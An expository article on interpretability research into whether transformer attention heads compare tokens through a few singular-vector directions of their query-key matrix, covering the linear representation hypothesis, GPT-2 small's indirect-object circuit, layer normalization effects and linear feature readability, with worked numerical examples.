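# The linear representation hypothesis and whether attention heads test for low-dimensional subspaces of their inputs

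## Attention heads, the residual stream and the claim

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It moves information between positions in a text. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), the head computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, then brings over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Anyone who runs the model can print these weights, but it is much harder to say which properties of a pair of tokens made the weight between them large.

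In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) suggested that a head's attention to a pair of tokens usually depends on a few directions in the vector the model keeps for each token. The head in effect tests whether both vectors have a large component along those directions. Their proposal depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns how models represent concepts.

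### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses because it is small, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position, and then passes through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every token separately. Each head and MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it.

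Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At the start of layer $\ell$ it is

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{earlier heads}} \text{head output} + \sum_{\text{earlier MLPs}} \text{MLP output}.$$

Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head (9, 9) is the tenth head of the tenth layer. Its input is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the 108 heads and nine MLPs in earlier layers. The other heads in layer 9 run in parallel with it, so their outputs are not part of its input. One head can influence another's attention only through this sum, either directly or through components in between.

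Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Applying the same rotation to the whole space and to every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behavior. The 412th entry of the vector therefore need not mean anything by itself. A search for meaning has to look at directions, which are combinations of many entries, and the architecture does not specify which directions are meaningful.

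### Queries, keys and the QK matrix

An attention head determines where to attend and, separately, what to carry over from there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes these functions as the QK circuit and the OV circuit, respectively. Franco and Crovella's claim concerns only the QK circuit.

Call the token that is looking the query token, with residual-stream vector $x_i$, and the token it looks at the key token, with vector $x_j$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector, and $x_j$ by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector. Both results are short. Their length, the head dimension, is 64 in GPT-2 small, which is 768 divided among 12 heads. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

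$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The matrix $\Omega$ is the QK matrix. For the purpose of scoring, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through this product, so $\Omega$ holds everything the head's weights contribute to the choice of where to attend. (A normalization step rescales each vector before the head reads it. Most of that step folds into the weights, and the remainder alters a vector's length but not its direction.)

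A function called softmax then turns the scores for one query token into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im}/\sqrt{64})}.$$

The sum stops at $i$ because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so adding five to every score changes nothing. If one key token outscores another by 8, dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ reduces the gap to 1, and the higher-scoring token gets $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the other. The weights must sum to one even when a head has no useful contribution to make at some token. Franco and Crovella note that in this case the weight normally goes to the first token of the text.

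The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For the QK matrix,

$$\operatorname{rank}(\Omega) \le \min(\operatorname{rank} W_Q, \operatorname{rank} W_K) \le 64.$$

$\Omega$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, but multiplying a vector by it first reduces the vector to 64 numbers, so the result can vary in at most 64 independent directions. Changing the key token's vector within a certain subspace of at least 704 dimensions therefore leaves every attention score the same. The query token's vector also has such a subspace, of at least 704 dimensions. GPT-2's heads also add constant offsets to their queries and keys. Franco and Crovella account for these by giving every residual-stream vector one extra entry that always equals 1, which makes the matrix 769 by 769 but keeps the limit of 64 independent directions.

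All of this follows from the head's shape, so it holds even for an untrained head with random weights. Any such head compares its two tokens inside a pair of subspaces of at most 64 dimensions, so a claim about low-dimensional subspaces is interesting only if those subspaces have well under 64 dimensions.

### Subspaces, projections and singular vectors

A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build from a few given vectors by scaling and adding them:

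$$\operatorname{span}\{u_1,\dots,u_n\} = \{a_1u_1 + \dots + a_nu_n\},$$

where the $a$'s can be any numbers. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace and a plane through the origin a two-dimensional one. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside and drops the rest. If the $u$'s have length one and stand at right angles to each other, the projection is

$$Px = (u_1^\top x)\,u_1 + \dots + (u_n^\top x)\,u_n.$$

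Projecting $(3, 4, 12)$ onto the plane of the first two axes gives $(3, 4, 0)$. The length of the projection, here 5, measures how much of the vector lies in the subspace.

The singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of rank one. For the QK matrix of a GPT-2 small head it reads

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

The $u_k$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors on the query side, and the $v_k$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors on the key side. Each singular value $\sigma_k$ is non-negative and gives the strength of the connection between $u_k$ and $v_k$. Each $u_k$ and its $v_k$ form a singular vector pair, which contributes one term to the attention score.

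This decomposition is appealing because it picks out directions in a space that has no natural ones, and it finds them from the head's weights, without text or labels. But every matrix has a singular value decomposition, so its existence is not evidence that the directions correspond to anything a person would recognize, or that the head uses only a few of them at a time.

### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

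Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a model represents, such as that a token is a person's name or that the same word occurred earlier. Being detectable is too weak a requirement, since a model's activations may contain information that the model never uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, also require the representation to be consistent in both geometry and meaning and to have some function in the model. They call a feature "of interest" to a head if its presence in a token can cause the head to attend to a token pair. Many features are not of interest to a given head and can be present at full strength without changing its attention.

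The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent features as directions, or as low-dimensional subspaces, in their activation space. An activation, such as a token's residual-stream vector, is then approximately the sum of the features present, each scaled by its intensity.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) documents wide variation in how the hypothesis is formulated. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) treats adding and scaling, rather than one-dimensionality, as what matters. The oldest familiar illustration comes from word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman", as though one fixed vector represented the change of gender.

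### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about the claim comes from one small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had the model GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 prompts, the model rated the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. Accuracy is lower when the correct name must be the model's top choice among all tokens; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7%.

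The task suits this kind of work because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 of the model's 144 heads that together carry out most of this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes. Four of the classes matter most for the claim. The head listed after each class name is one that Franco and Crovella use as an example of that class.

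- Duplicate-token heads, such as (3, 0), attend from the second "John" back to the first and add a signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous-token heads, such as (4, 11), attend to the token immediately before and copy information about it forward.
- S-inhibition heads, such as (8, 6), attend from the last token to the second "John" and write something there that steers later heads away from the subject (the S).
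- Name mover heads, such as (9, 9), attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The evidence for these roles comes mainly from path patching. The experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt but replaces one head's output, along one route through the network, with the output the same head gave on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, that route contributed to the preference. When Wang and colleagues patched the route from the four S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers, the name movers put more of their attention on the first "John" and less on "Mary". So what one head writes into the last token's vector changes which tokens a later head attends to.

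Wang and colleagues also used prompts that put two possible cues in conflict to show that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the subject's identity and its position, and that position has the larger effect. However, their patches replaced all 768 numbers of a head's output at once, so the results show that the output affects the name movers but not which directions within it are responsible.

### The claim

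Franco and Crovella studied IOI in GPT-2 small to find those directions. They make their claim in the discussion at the end of the paper, where they consider possible mechanisms for what they measured. "For cases where the linear representation hypothesis holds", they expect an attention head to be "testing for a pair of low-dimensional subspaces in the inputs", one in the query token's vector and one in the key token's. They also expect training to shape some of the head's singular vectors to match those subspaces.

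"Testing" is a figure of speech here, since a head computes a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. The score is high when both vectors have large components of the right sign in the relevant subspaces. For name mover (9, 9), the query-side subspace would contain whatever the S-inhibition heads wrote at the last token, and the key-side subspace would contain whatever marks "Mary" as a name.

The cautious wording is reasonable, because the claim is an expectation that rests on a hypothesis about representation. Franco and Crovella also name an exception. A head that detects identical tokens, like (3, 0), has to compare nearly everything about the two vectors, so they expect it to use most or all of its singular vectors. The claim could also fail more widely. Ordinary heads might spread their scores over all 64 pairs, or the few directions that dominate a score might have no effect on what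 the model does.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella later made the stronger claim that the features a head uses tend to line up with its individual singular vectors, often one feature to one vector. This is stronger because a head could test a three-dimensional subspace spanned by three of its singular vectors even if none of the three matched a recognizable feature.

If the claim is right, one can read off why a head attended where it did, which interpretability research has had trouble doing. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain that their earlier work at Anthropic traced a model's answers back through chains of features but took the attention weights as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is shown a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The earlier method could show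 that the model had attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended there rather than to some other word. For many prompts, they write, this omission made the traces useless. In February 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still described the field as lacking tools for the question. Franco and Crovella's proposal would supply one that needs only the head's weights and a single run of the model. Projecting the two tokens' vectors onto the tested subspaces would isolate the part of each token that the attention depended on.

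## How one attention score tests two tokens at once

### A sum of products

The QK matrix turns two vectors of 768 numbers into one score. To see what goes into that score, put the singular value decomposition into the formula and multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top\Big)x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64}(x_i^\top u_k)\;\sigma_k\;(v_k^\top x_j).$$

The number $x_i^\top u_k$ measures how far the query token's vector extends along $u_k$, and it is negative if the vector points the other way. The number $v_k^\top x_j$ measures the same thing for the key token's vector along $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. The 64 products add up to exactly the score.

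Because the factors multiply, each term behaves like a logical AND. If the query token has no component along $u_k$, the term is zero however far the key token extends along $v_k$, and vice versa. The AND is soft because a strong match on one side can partly make up for a weak match on the other. For example, projections of 6 and 1 give the same product as projections of 2 and 3. Layer normalization limits this effect because it gives every vector roughly the same length before it reaches the head, and a projection cannot be longer than the vector.

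The terms then add, so one head can run several tests at once, and a negative term can cancel a positive one. Kamath and colleagues found an example with two tests in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". They split the attention scores by features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Features for "Mary" on the query token interacted with features for "token after Mary" on the key token. Independently, features for the name of an aunt or uncle, present on both tokens, interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, were weak.

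Splitting a score by features requires a term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature, so 100 features on each side give 10,000 terms. Splitting it by the singular vectors of $\Omega$ leaves only 64 terms, because $u_k^\top \Omega\, v_m = 0$ whenever $k$ and $m$ differ. However, this decomposition doesn't identify what each term represents.

### A worked example

Take a head that works in three dimensions instead of 768, with the QK matrix

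$$\Omega = 4\,e_1e_2^\top + 2\,e_2e_3^\top,$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are unit vectors along the axes. This is already a singular value decomposition. The pair with strength 4 multiplies the query token's first coordinate by the key token's second. The pair with strength 2 multiplies the query token's second coordinate by the key token's third. For the query token $(3,0,1)$ and the key token $(0,2,1)$, the score is

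$$4\cdot 3\cdot 2 \;+\; 2\cdot 0\cdot 1 = 24.$$

The entire score comes from the strength-4 pair. The strength-2 pair adds nothing because the query token has no component along $e_2$, even though the key token has one along $e_3$. The query token's third coordinate doesn't affect the score because neither pair uses it.

Other inputs to the same head show what the AND does and does not require:

| Query token | Key token | Strength-4 term | Strength-2 term | Score |
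|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| (−3, 0, 1) | (0, −2, 1) | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| (3, 0, 1) | (0, −2, 1) | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| (3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 6, 0) | (0, 2, 5) | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With the key token $(0,0,5)$, the score is zero even though both tokens have large components in the subspaces that the head reads, because the query token matches one pair of singular vectors and the key token matches the other. A phrase like "testing for a pair of subspaces" is therefore slightly imprecise. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella say more exactly that the score is large only when the two tokens' features match the same pair of singular vectors.

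The bottom row has the highest score, and all of it comes from the weaker pair. The singular value is only one of three factors, so a pair with one of the head's smaller singular values can still determine where the head attends.

The two rows that score 24 differ in the signs of both tokens. Two negative projections multiply to a positive number, so a term tests whether the projections have the same sign, and it lowers the score if they don't. The signs in the decomposition are also ambiguous, because replacing $u_k$ and $v_k$ with $-u_k$ and $-v_k$ leaves their product unchanged, and software may return either version. For each token pair, Franco and Crovella choose the version in which the query token's projection onto $u_k$ is positive. If the term raises the score, the key token's projection onto $v_k$ is then positive too.

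That convention makes terms easier to compare, but it also makes it easy to miss that a single pair of singular vectors can raise a score in two ways, which may have different meanings. The two tokens' components along the vectors can both be positive or both be negative. Suppose that closing brackets have a component along $u_k$ and opening brackets have one along $v_k$, while pronouns have a component along $-u_k$ and names have one along $-v_k$. The same term would then raise the scores of closing brackets attending to opening brackets and of pronouns attending to names. It would also lower the score of a closing bracket attending to a name. Interpreting a singular vector therefore requires looking at its positive and negative directions separately.

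### What every head does and what needs evidence

The argument so far does not depend on what the model represents. The limit of 64 dimensions and the sum of 64 products both hold even for a head with random weights.

The empirical claim adds three requirements. For a given pair of tokens, far fewer than 64 terms should account for the score. The same terms should recur when the head does the same job on other texts, and their directions should be meaningful. Any one of these could fail while the others hold. For example, a head might build every score from three terms but use a different three each time, or it might use the same three throughout without their directions corresponding to anything a person could name.

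Franco and Crovella's sparse decomposition hypothesis is about which terms of an attention score are large. Suppose a head's task requires it to detect components in a pair of low-dimensional subspaces, and its two inputs have significant components there. Under the hypothesis, the products $(x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)$ will then be large "for a distinct subset of values of $k$". This subset, $S_{ij}$, depends on the head, the token pair and the task. They leave a precise definition of "task" to future work.

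If attention heads test for low-dimensional subspaces, we would expect an attention score to have only a few large terms. But other things could also produce a few large terms.

To find $S_{ij}$, the paper separates signal from noise by treating as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose a head had six terms with values 12, 9, 3, −1, −2 and −4, which add up to a score of 17. The four smallest sum to −4, so they are all noise. Adding the 9 would bring that sum to 5, so the 12 and the 9 are the signal. Because the noise sums to zero or less, the signal must sum to at least the whole score, so the rule selects the fewest terms that reach the score.

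The selected terms define the tested subspaces:

$$\mathcal{U} = \operatorname{span}\{u_k : k \in S_{ij}\}, \qquad \mathcal{V} = \operatorname{span}\{v_k : k \in S_{ij}\}.$$

Projecting the query token onto $\mathcal{U}$ and the key token onto $\mathcal{V}$ splits each vector into a signal part and a remainder. The two signal parts together contribute approximately the full score, and the two remainders contribute approximately zero. The signal part of one token and the remainder of the other contribute exactly zero, because the score has no cross terms between non-matching singular vectors.

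In GPT-2 small the rule usually selects 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. But the rule gives fairly small counts even where there is no structure. If the 64 terms were independent random draws from a bell curve centered on zero, their total would have a standard deviation eight times that of a single term. The largest four or five terms would typically be enough to reach a total of that size, since the others mostly cancel. A small count is therefore little evidence of structure until it is compared with the count for arbitrary directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella later made such a comparison by randomly rotating the singular vectors.

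Recurrence is less likely to happen by chance. If the terms were purely random, different pairs would rank highest for each text, although pairs with large singular values would do so somewhat more often.

Franco and Crovella consider their rule imperfect and "perhaps too permissive". It also treats every negative term as noise, however large. They observed that a few strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token, so the rule discards part of the head's computation.

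### Offsets, and tests with only one side

With the constant offsets $b_Q$ and $b_K$ in GPT-2's queries and keys, the score is a sum of four parts:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + b_Q^\top b_K.$$

Franco and Crovella's extra entry of 1, which turns $x$ into $\tilde{x} = (x, 1)$, gathers all four into one matrix:

$$s_{ij} = \tilde{x}_i^\top \begin{pmatrix} W_Q^\top W_K & W_Q^\top b_K \\ b_Q^\top W_K & b_Q^\top b_K \end{pmatrix} \tilde{x}_j.$$

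Everything above then applies to the larger matrix. Each projection now includes a constant, because the last entry of the singular vector always multiplies 1. To find what a token itself contributed, Franco and Crovella project the longer vector and then drop the extra entry.

Two of the four parts, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K$ and $b_Q^\top b_K$, have no effect on attention. They don't involve the key token, so they shift all of a query token's scores equally, and softmax removes the shift. The part $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ does affect attention, but it is an exception to the AND because it depends only on the key token and adds the same amount to that token's score for every query token.

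Kamath and colleagues saw such preferences in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the heads that continued "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", a constant term on the query side interacted with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads favor names regardless of the query. In a multiple-choice prompt, they found heads with a similar preference for correct answers, which became stronger when the context called for choosing a correct answer.

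There is more than one way to absorb the offsets. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method called ACC++ that adds a fixed vector to each token instead of an extra entry:

$$s_{ij} = (x_i + c_Q)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\,(x_j + c_K).$$

This keeps the QK matrix at its original size, and a related step handles rotary position encoding. It requires that each weight matrix have full rank and that a computer can invert its action accurately. The test for accuracy was the condition number, which measures how much a matrix can magnify numerical errors. It was below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The two treatments of the offsets give identical scores, but their singular vectors will generally differ because they apply the singular value decomposition to different matrices.

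### Only differences between scores matter

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 24 alone does not determine how much attention a token receives. If every available key token has a 2 in its second coordinate, the query token $(3,0,1)$ scores 24 with all of them and the head spreads its attention evenly. An explanation of attention therefore has to show why one score is higher than the others.

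Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, do this with a quantity they call relative attention. It is the score of a token pair minus the average score of the competing key tokens. If the query token is the $i$-th in the text, it has $i-1$ competitors for each key token, and the formula is

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}.$$

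This is linear in the scores, so it splits into the same 64 terms:

$$r_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64}(x_i^\top u_k)\;\sigma_k\;v_k^\top(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average vector of the competitors. On the key side, the head in effect tests how the key token differs from its competitors. Anything that all the key tokens share drops out.

This can change which term seems to explain the attention. In the three-dimensional head, the query token $(3,1,0)$ scores 30 with the key token $(0,2,3)$ and 24 with the key token $(0,2,0)$. The strength-4 pair contributes 24 points to both scores, so the difference of 6 comes entirely from the strength-2 pair. Looking only at the raw score of 30, one would wrongly take the strength-4 pair to be the main reason for attending to $(0,2,3)$. The 2024 rule worked on raw scores and was open to this mistake. The later papers apply the same rule to relative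 attention. According to the 2025 paper's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the method looks for the smallest set of singular vectors that sums to the relative attention.

The poster also states that if a key token receives more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. With more than an equal share, the exponential of the token's score exceeds the average of the competitors' exponentials, which is at least the exponential of their average score. The token's score must therefore be above the competitors' average.

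The guarantee does not work in reverse. Suppose three key tokens have scores of 2, 3 and −10 after the division by $\sqrt{64}$. The first token's competitors average −3.5, so its relative attention is 5.5. Yet it gets only 27% of the attention, less than an equal third, because the token with a score of 3 gets nearly all the rest. Relative attention counts every competitor equally, whereas softmax depends mostly on the strongest ones. For this reason, ACC++ uses the actual attention weight instead of relative attention. This is more accurate, but the weight is not a sum of 64 terms, so the method has to estimate each term's share.

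### Layer normalization

Before a head reads a vector, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned offset. Franco and Crovella fold the subtraction, the multiplication and the offset into the model's weight matrices without changing any score. They cannot fold in the division because the divisor differs from token to token. The division scales all 64 of the vector's projections by the same factor.

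For the query token, this division is fairly harmless. Ignoring offsets, it multiplies all the query's scores by the same factor, which makes attention sharper or flatter but keeps the key tokens in the same order. Each key token has its own factor, however, so dividing the key tokens can change their order. Suppose a head scores key tokens only by their first coordinate, and the two key tokens are $(3,4,12)$ and $(2,1,2)$. Before the division, the first token scores higher. The vectors have lengths 13 and 3, so scaling both to length 1 leaves first coordinates of about 0.23 and 0.67. The second token now scores much higher because of coordinates that the head does not read.

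*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) analyzes this interference for subspaces that could each determine an attention pattern without the rest of the vector. It shows that the shared divisor generally makes these subspaces depend on each other, unless they are perpendicular and the content of each keeps a constant length, a strict arrangement it calls orthogonal spheres. The paper also predicts that large enough interference can make a head that concentrates on one token switch abruptly to another. So a head's score depends on the tested subspaces and, through each token's divisor, on everything else in the vector.

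### Singular vectors depend on the coordinates

Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix, and $W_K$ by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, changes the queries and keys but leaves the QK matrix $\Omega$ and every attention score the same. The individual entries of a query vector are therefore arbitrary, which is a good reason to decompose $\Omega$ rather than $W_Q$ or $W_K$ separately.

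The other change takes place in the residual stream, and decomposing $\Omega$ does not protect against it. Replace every vector $x$ with $Mx$, where $M$ is invertible, and adjust the QK matrix to match:

$$\Omega' = (M^{-1})^\top\,\Omega\,M^{-1}, \qquad (Mx_i)^\top\,\Omega'\,(Mx_j) = x_i^\top\,\Omega\,x_j.$$

If $M$ is a rotation, the singular vectors rotate along with everything else, and each of the 64 terms keeps its value. If $M$ stretches some directions more than others, the decomposition changes, because singular vectors must be perpendicular and have length one, and stretching alters angles and lengths.

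A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. The matrix

$$\Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 3 and 1. Its top singular vector lies at 45 degrees, on both the query and the key side. Doubling the second coordinate of every vector turns the matrix into

$$\Omega' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values of about 2.15 and 0.35. Its top singular vector is approximately $(0.96, 0.29)$. Taking the dot product of this vector with $(x_1, 2x_2)$ gives $0.96x_1 + 0.58x_2$, so in the original coordinates the direction read is $(0.96, 0.58)$. That is an angle of about 31 degrees. No score has changed, but the "most important direction" has moved by 14 degrees.

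The number of terms can change too. If a query token and a key token are both $(1,1)$ in the original coordinates, their score is 6, all of it from the top pair. After the doubling, the score is still 6, but 5.08 comes from one pair and 0.92 from the other. Under Franco and Crovella's rule, the score would have one term in the original coordinates and two in the new ones.

The choice of $M$ does not affect the limit of 64 dimensions or the set of changes to a token that leave its scores the same. It can change the individual singular vectors and the number of large terms, so evidence that a head uses "three singular vectors" always depends on the choice of coordinates.

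Layer normalization gives some reason to prefer GPT-2's own coordinates, up to rotation. It divides each centered vector by a quantity proportional to the vector's ordinary length. Rotating the centered vectors preserves that length but stretching them changes it, so stretching the residual stream would change what the model computes unless one also rewrote the normalization. The model therefore has a standard of length, and with it a standard of perpendicularity, which a singular value decomposition needs.

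However, after the division, layer normalization multiplies each entry by a learned number, which is the same kind of stretch as in the example. One can decompose the QK matrix that acts on vectors before this multiplication, as Franco and Crovella do by folding the learned numbers into the weights, or the one that acts on vectors after it. Both matrices give the same scores for the head, but their singular vectors generally differ.

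The standard of length also affects the model's computation only through one divisor per token. It does not make the model's features perpendicular or spread them evenly over the available directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella proved for a simplified head that when features are unevenly spread, training produces singular vectors that are distorted versions of the features.

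## What the linear representation hypothesis must say for the claim to hold

Franco and Crovella limit their claim to cases where the linear representation hypothesis holds. In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. Researchers use it for several different statements, so the condition is hard to check as stated. Some of these statements are stronger than the attention claim needs, and others are too weak to support it.

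### Concepts as directions in the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the best-known formal version in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They noticed that people meant three things by the hypothesis. The first is that a concept is a direction that pairs of words share, like the gender direction in the "king" and "queen" example. The second is that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of an activation's entries fitted to predict a property, can measure the concept. The third is that adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activation can change the concept.

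To connect the three, they start from the last step of a language model:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the model's final vector for the text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector for the candidate next word $y$. A concept is anything that can vary on its own, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. A concept $W$ has a linear representation among the word vectors if there is one vector $\bar\gamma_W$ such that

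$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and the same is true, with its own $\alpha$, of every other pair of words that differs only in $W$.

Park and colleagues prove that this vector, $\bar\gamma_W$, also works as a probe. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to $\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma_W$. The concept can also have a second vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, in the same space as the text's representation $\lambda(x)$. Adding it to $\lambda(x)$ raises the odds of "queen" against "king" but doesn't change the odds for separable concepts, such as the choice between "King" and "king".

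The two vectors generally point in different directions, and the angle between any two concepts depends on the choice of coordinates, as it does for singular vectors. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Under it, the two vectors for a concept become one. They estimate it as

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma',$$

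where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. Their theory allows many such inner products, and they have no principle for preferring this one beyond its simple form.

They tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical contrasts. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair extended along it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did. They also added multiples of the gender vector to the model's representation of the text "Long live the". A small multiple made "queen" the most likely next word, and a larger one pushed "king" out of the top five.

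They also found that most pairs of concepts are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such arrangements appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

A more basic problem for attention heads is that the equation describes only the final vector, whereas name mover (9, 9) reads the residual stream at the start of layer 9. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that later theoretical work has the same restriction. This work includes *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the account to features with no natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. "Is a person's name" is a feature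 of this kind. So the theory does not cover the layers where most heads read their inputs. Experiments, however, find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

### Features wider than a line

The attention claim is about subspaces, so it needs a version of the hypothesis that allows for them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide the usual hypothesis into two statements. One is that every feature lies along a line. The other is that an activation is a sum of the few features present. They dispute the first and keep the second, writing an activation as

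$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i.$$

If a feature is one-dimensional, $f_i$ is a number and $V_i$ is a single vector. Otherwise $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, and $V_i$ has one column for each number. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular.

Engels and colleagues require that no rotation and shift can split a multidimensional feature into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Without this condition, any group of one-dimensional features could count as a single multidimensional feature. Latitude and longitude fail the test because they may vary independently. A dog's breed fails because it amounts to a set of yes-or-no features, only one of which is active at a time.

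### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two properties that researchers have often treated as equivalent. A model *stores* features linearly if its activation is a sum $x = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its storage vector. A feature is linearly *readable* if there is a probe vector $b_i$ for which $b_i^\top x$ is close to $z_i$. Putting the sum into the probe gives

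$$b_i^\top x = z_i\,(b_i^\top a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i^\top a_j).$$

The probe works if $b_i^\top a_i$ is close to 1 and the remaining sum, the interference from other features, is small. Each probe vector must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage vectors, but the storage vectors do not have to be perpendicular to each other.

For example, suppose a model stores "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.8, 0.6)$, which are 37 degrees apart. The probe $(1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe $(0, \tfrac{5}{3})$ does the reverse. Each probe reads its feature exactly, even though it points in a different direction from that feature's storage vector. But the probes are longer than the storage vectors, so they amplify noise. Garg and colleagues prove that if all vectors have length close to one, a feature's probe and storage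 vectors nearly coincide and different features are nearly perpendicular.

They then bound the number of dimensions $d$ that a model needs for $m$ features when at most $k$ are present at a time. If any decoding method is allowed, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice, up to a constant factor. Linear decoding needs at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$, and about $k^2\log m$ suffice. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear decoding is compatible with superposition. But with linear decoding, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of $k$ rather than in proportion to $k$.

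The square comes from interference between features. Keeping the total error below $\varepsilon$ whichever $k$ features are present requires each feature to contribute at most about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must be at least about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$.

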